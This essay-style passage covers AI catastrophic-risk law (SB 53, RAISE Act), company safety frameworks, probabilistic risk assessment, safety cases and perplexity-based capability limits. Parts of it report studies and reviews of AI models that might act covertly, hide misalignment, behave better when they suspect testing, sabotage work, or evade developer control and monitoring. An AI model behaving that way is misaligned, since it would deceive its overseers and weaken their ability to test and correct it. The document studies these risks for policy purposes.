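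### Laws that start from the size of the disaster

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it.

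SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. The law also protects employees who raise concerns.

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. That version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to adopt California's definition and remove the ban.

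| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The ban was the only duty in these texts that would have required judging whether a model was too dangerous to release. Legislators may have dropped it because nobody knew how to tell when a risk was unreasonable. But technology companies had also lobbied hard against the bill, so the change is weak evidence that measurability was the obstacle.

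Without the ban, a company can comply with both laws without knowing the probability of a catastrophe, because neither sets a maximum probability. The medical-software standard is also based on the worst possible injury, but it then specifies what work the developer must do, whereas SB 53 mostly lets the developer decide. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that California can fine a company for violating its own framework, but that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promises to "consider" a pause, it is hard to show that it broke the promise. For any company large enough to have these duties, the fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

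A law like this may even encourage companies to promise less. In October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the AI company Anthropic for publishing, alongside its main safety policy, a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that contained nothing binding on models it uses internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility and said the company had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

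Other critics object that such laws focus on hypothetical disasters while AI is already hurting people. The definition does leave a lot out. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides over a year, none would count towards the threshold, because they would be separate incidents and wouldn't involve a weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. Wrongful benefit decisions wouldn't count either, however many families lost their homes. But in California, at least, attention to catastrophes did not prevent action on a present harm. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

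Federal legislation could still override both laws. A draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have replaced significant parts of state law, and Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing.

### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

The frameworks that SB 53 requires already existed as voluntary policies. Twelve companies published them after a 2024 summit in Seoul, under names such as "responsible scaling policy" and "preparedness framework". Most rely on capability thresholds. A typical threshold is the point at which a model could substantially help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. A developer can test for this ability with an uplift study, in which beginners attempt a harmless stand-in task. If the model crosses the threshold, the company is supposed to add safeguards before going further.

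Stelling and colleagues describe a complete framework. A company would first state the probability and severity of harm it accepts. It would then pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for its safeguards. For instance, once a model helps beginners finish 40 per cent of a test task, its filters might have to stop 99.9 per cent of dangerous requests. If people made 1,000 such requests a year, about one would get through. Whether that is tolerable depends on the level of risk the company accepts, and the frameworks are weakest at defining that level. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on it, and many used words like "severe" without saying when they apply.

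The raters, who work mainly at the French non-profit SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent. The table compares the median company with an imaginary one that copied the best practices in the group.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practice combined |
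|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment, meaning the safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The right-hand column fits the claim about measurability fairly well. Someone in the industry has worked out how to do most of the governance, which can be borrowed from other fields, while even the best risk analysis is poor. But the medians for governance and risk analysis are almost equal. If difficulty of measurement were the main obstacle, the typical company should have done much better on governance. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, which requires no new science of AI.

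These scores measure what companies have promised in writing. A company could have careful practices that it never published, or publish good ones and ignore them. The criteria also follow a proposal led by Siméon Campos, one of the raters, and the companies never agreed to meet them. Someone with a different view of good risk management might rank the companies differently, but the median score of 18 per cent would be unlikely to rise enough to count as good.

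The frameworks concentrate on known risks, chiefly weapons and cyberattacks, and most companies scored near zero on looking for unknown ones. The frameworks also mention loss of control, but often with research plans in place of safeguards. Among severe risks, they favour those that have tests. They don't favour mild harms over severe ones, since weapons and cyberattacks are themselves severe risks.

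*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) continues the work of an Oxford-led group that compared developers' practices with mature standards in 2025. In the conventional process it takes from ISO standards, an organisation first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then looks for hazards, estimates their likelihood and consequences, and only then decides which risks to accept. A capability threshold combines most of these steps into one judgement. It doesn't account for how many people would misuse the model or how much damage they would do, so the same threshold could be cautious for a model with a thousand users and reckless for one with a billion.

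The standards aren't ready to take over, though. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models. A risk assessment normally begins with a product's intended use, which a large language model doesn't really have, and most organisations don't systematically list the ways someone could misuse their systems. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that an area may appear to have few open problems only because nobody has explored it enough to describe them.

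Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists new versions of its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Revisions can be justified, since early thresholds are partly guesses. But Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why, so outsiders can't tell whether those companies had learned something or were backsliding. Calvin similarly complained that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy abandoned its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not provide enough assurance of safety. Amodei again cited flexibility.

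It is hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, even with good access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's reviewers had seen extensive private data, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

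### Adding up rough probabilities

Probabilistic risk assessment tries to estimate the risk itself. Engineers trace the chains of events that could lead to a disaster, estimate the probability of each link, and multiply those probabilities. In a nuclear plant, a chain might run from a stuck valve to a failed pump to a melted core. For a power network, engineers can combine the known failure rates of generators, transformers and breakers. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that a modern AI model can't be analyzed this way because it has no separate components with their own failure rates. It may also fail through a chain of events that no one had traced.

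One method of assessing AI risk begins with a list of a model's capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to. Assessors trace how each could lead to harm in society and choose broad bands for likelihood and severity, often a factor of ten wide. They record the evidence and assumptions behind every choice, and a workbook combines the estimates into a report card. Assessors can choose a band without test results, though test results can help narrow it.

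Suppose assessors want to know how many deaths a year to expect from criminals who use a model to attack a hospital network.

| Link in the chain | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that seriously try each year | 1 | 10 |
| Chance that a group gets past the model's safeguards | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that the model's help turns failure into success | 0.1% | 10% |
| Deaths if the attack succeeds | 100 | 10,000 |

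Multiplying the low estimates gives 0.001 deaths a year, and multiplying the high ones gives 1,000. These results differ by a factor of a million, although none of the individual ranges looks absurd.

The estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If each range has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the total has a 90 per cent chance of lying between about 0.03 and 38 deaths a year, which is still a range of about 1,400 to 1. A regulator willing to accept one expected death a year could not tell whether to allow the model. The errors may well not be independent, since an assessor who is too relaxed about safeguards is probably too relaxed about the rest.

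The exercise is more useful for deciding what to do next. Safeguards that let through half as many groups would halve the expected deaths, whichever estimates are right. The table also shows which research would help. If a study of the model's usefulness to beginners narrowed the third range from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10, without shifting its midpoint, the overall range would shrink from a factor of 1,400 to about 440. A better count of the groups that try could not narrow the overall range as much, because the range for that count is already narrower.

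The nuclear industry's experience supports this modest view. In 1974, five years before Three Mile Island, an early probabilistic risk assessment sponsored by the government ranked small pipe breaks above large ones. Its ranking held up, but a review group told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1978 that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its absolute figures. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. AI assessors have much less evidence to work with than those engineers did, and they have no track record yet to show whether their rankings are reliable.

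The most serious objection is that multiplication works only on chains of events somebody has thought of. A table of hospital attacks doesn't help estimate the risk of a disaster that nobody entered in the workbook. Wisakanto and colleagues try to reduce this problem by having assessors work through a broad list of a model's features instead of a list of well-known dangers. They also leave room for the unexpected in the final estimate, though how much room to leave is again a guess.

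### Arguing that a system is safe enough

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Its conclusion doesn't need to be a number. The company that wants to run the system has to make the argument, and someone else can challenge it.

Britain adopted safety cases for offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, workers on the North Sea platform started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. Government inspectors had visited the platform the month before. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that such inspections were a poor test of how a company managed safety, and that operators should have to show that their major hazards were under control.

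Regulations followed in 1992. An operator now has to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, explain how it controls them, and show that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The platform can't operate until the regulator accepts the case. The operator can support different parts of the case with different evidence, such as a calculation for a blast wall, a test for a valve and a drill for the evacuation plan, without having to observe how often platforms explode.

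Britain has had no offshore disaster on that scale since. But by the rule of three, thirty years without one only rules out an average of more than one a decade, and platforms changed in many other ways in that time. The safety case deserves some credit, but we can't tell how much from the accident record.

The method can also fail badly, partly because people paid to argue that something is safe will usually find an argument. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, about a year after contractors had completed its safety case. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the dangers that probably caused the fire. The contractors had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for thirty years, and treated the work as paperwork.

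AI developers have started writing something similar. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer can argue that the model isn't able to cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it is unlikely to try. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic used all three arguments to support the conclusion that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Its eight claims included that the models probably aren't very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit the damage from known problems.

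Readers can at least see where an argument like this might be wrong, and Anthropic itself lists some of the possibilities. The models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, their abilities might jump suddenly as they get larger, and some misalignment might appear only in situations nobody has tested.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument in a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mostly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld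 from the public version of the report made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

Agreement on the conclusion is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. The reviewers were most convinced by the argument that the model is safe because it can't do much harm. That argument won't apply to a more capable model, and AI developers are building more capable models as fast as they can. An argument based on good monitoring or good values might hold for longer.

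Earlier METR reviews had found other weaknesses in Anthropic's risk assessments. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, which makes any measurement of its behaviour less reliable. In March, METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work concerned this problem. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk of models automating AI research.

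None of these reviewers had the power of Britain's offshore regulator, which can refuse to let a platform operate. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. METR got much more access for the later assessment of automated research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, but readers have to take the reasoning behind them largely on trust, which defeats much of the purpose of writing the argument down.

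### A speed limit based on prediction

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to their models' capabilities, which would be much simpler to check. No company would pass a limit until it had shown that its safeguards were adequate. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

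During pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. If it gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next, then over n tokens

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gives the right token a one-in-four probability has a perplexity of 4, as if it were picking at random from four options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity.

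Perplexity would reflect gains from more efficient training, unlike the EU's threshold for computing power. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes two people from METR who welcomed the idea, one of them partly for this reason. OpenAI also published its own results back to GPT-3.5, which puts it at some disadvantage because competitors can now see how its pretraining is going.

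Those results are also the best evidence against relying on perplexity alone. Mowshowitz points out that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. OpenAI's progress between the two models came mainly from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. OpenAI concedes that it had only a small amount of unseen text to test on, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

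Comparing companies' models is harder still, because each company splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give the word "hazardous" a probability of 1 in 64. One treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity is 64. The other splits it into three tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 4, so its perplexity is 4, even though its prediction is equally good. Measuring loss per character instead of per token solves this problem, but companies would still have to agree on which text to use.

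On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing the company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems, so it misses much of what makes them capable. It is also easy to game, and a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

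Gaming this measure would be unusual because a company would want a bad score. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a deliberately silly example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains one, but it could still be brilliant at everything else. An inspector would notice the missing letter but might miss a subtler trick.

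Ivanov also tried to estimate how much a limit would slow progress. He compared the perplexity of 19 downloadable reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with their scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best downloadable models improved by 13.3. Progress outside pretraining was therefore about 52 per cent as fast as overall progress (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If this held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress.

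That could still be worth having. But the estimate comes from years when companies were free to improve both stages of training. If one stage were capped, they would probably put more money and talent into the other, just as refinery managers in the multitask model move effort to whatever the company rewards. Progress at fixed perplexity might then speed up, which is Kaplan's worry about reinforcement learning.

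The two sides disagree less than the argument over a single measure suggests. As Kaplan describes it, Pachocki's proposal combines loss with other measurements, so the objection that loss misses a lot applies mainly to using it alone. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had offered three measures, covering how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These are closer to what people fear, but less precisely defined. Anthropic estimated, partly from ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, but another company could count "leading" quite differently.

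Perplexity would be safest as a warning sign that triggers closer examination. Treating it as proof of safety would repeat the mistake doctors made with suppressed heartbeats. The harder half of OpenAI's proposal is its condition for moving past a limit: a company's ability to understand and monitor its models must have reached some milestone. Perplexity can't be used to tell when that has happened, and when METR's reviewers looked at one company's monitoring in October, the private evidence made them less confident in that monitoring.
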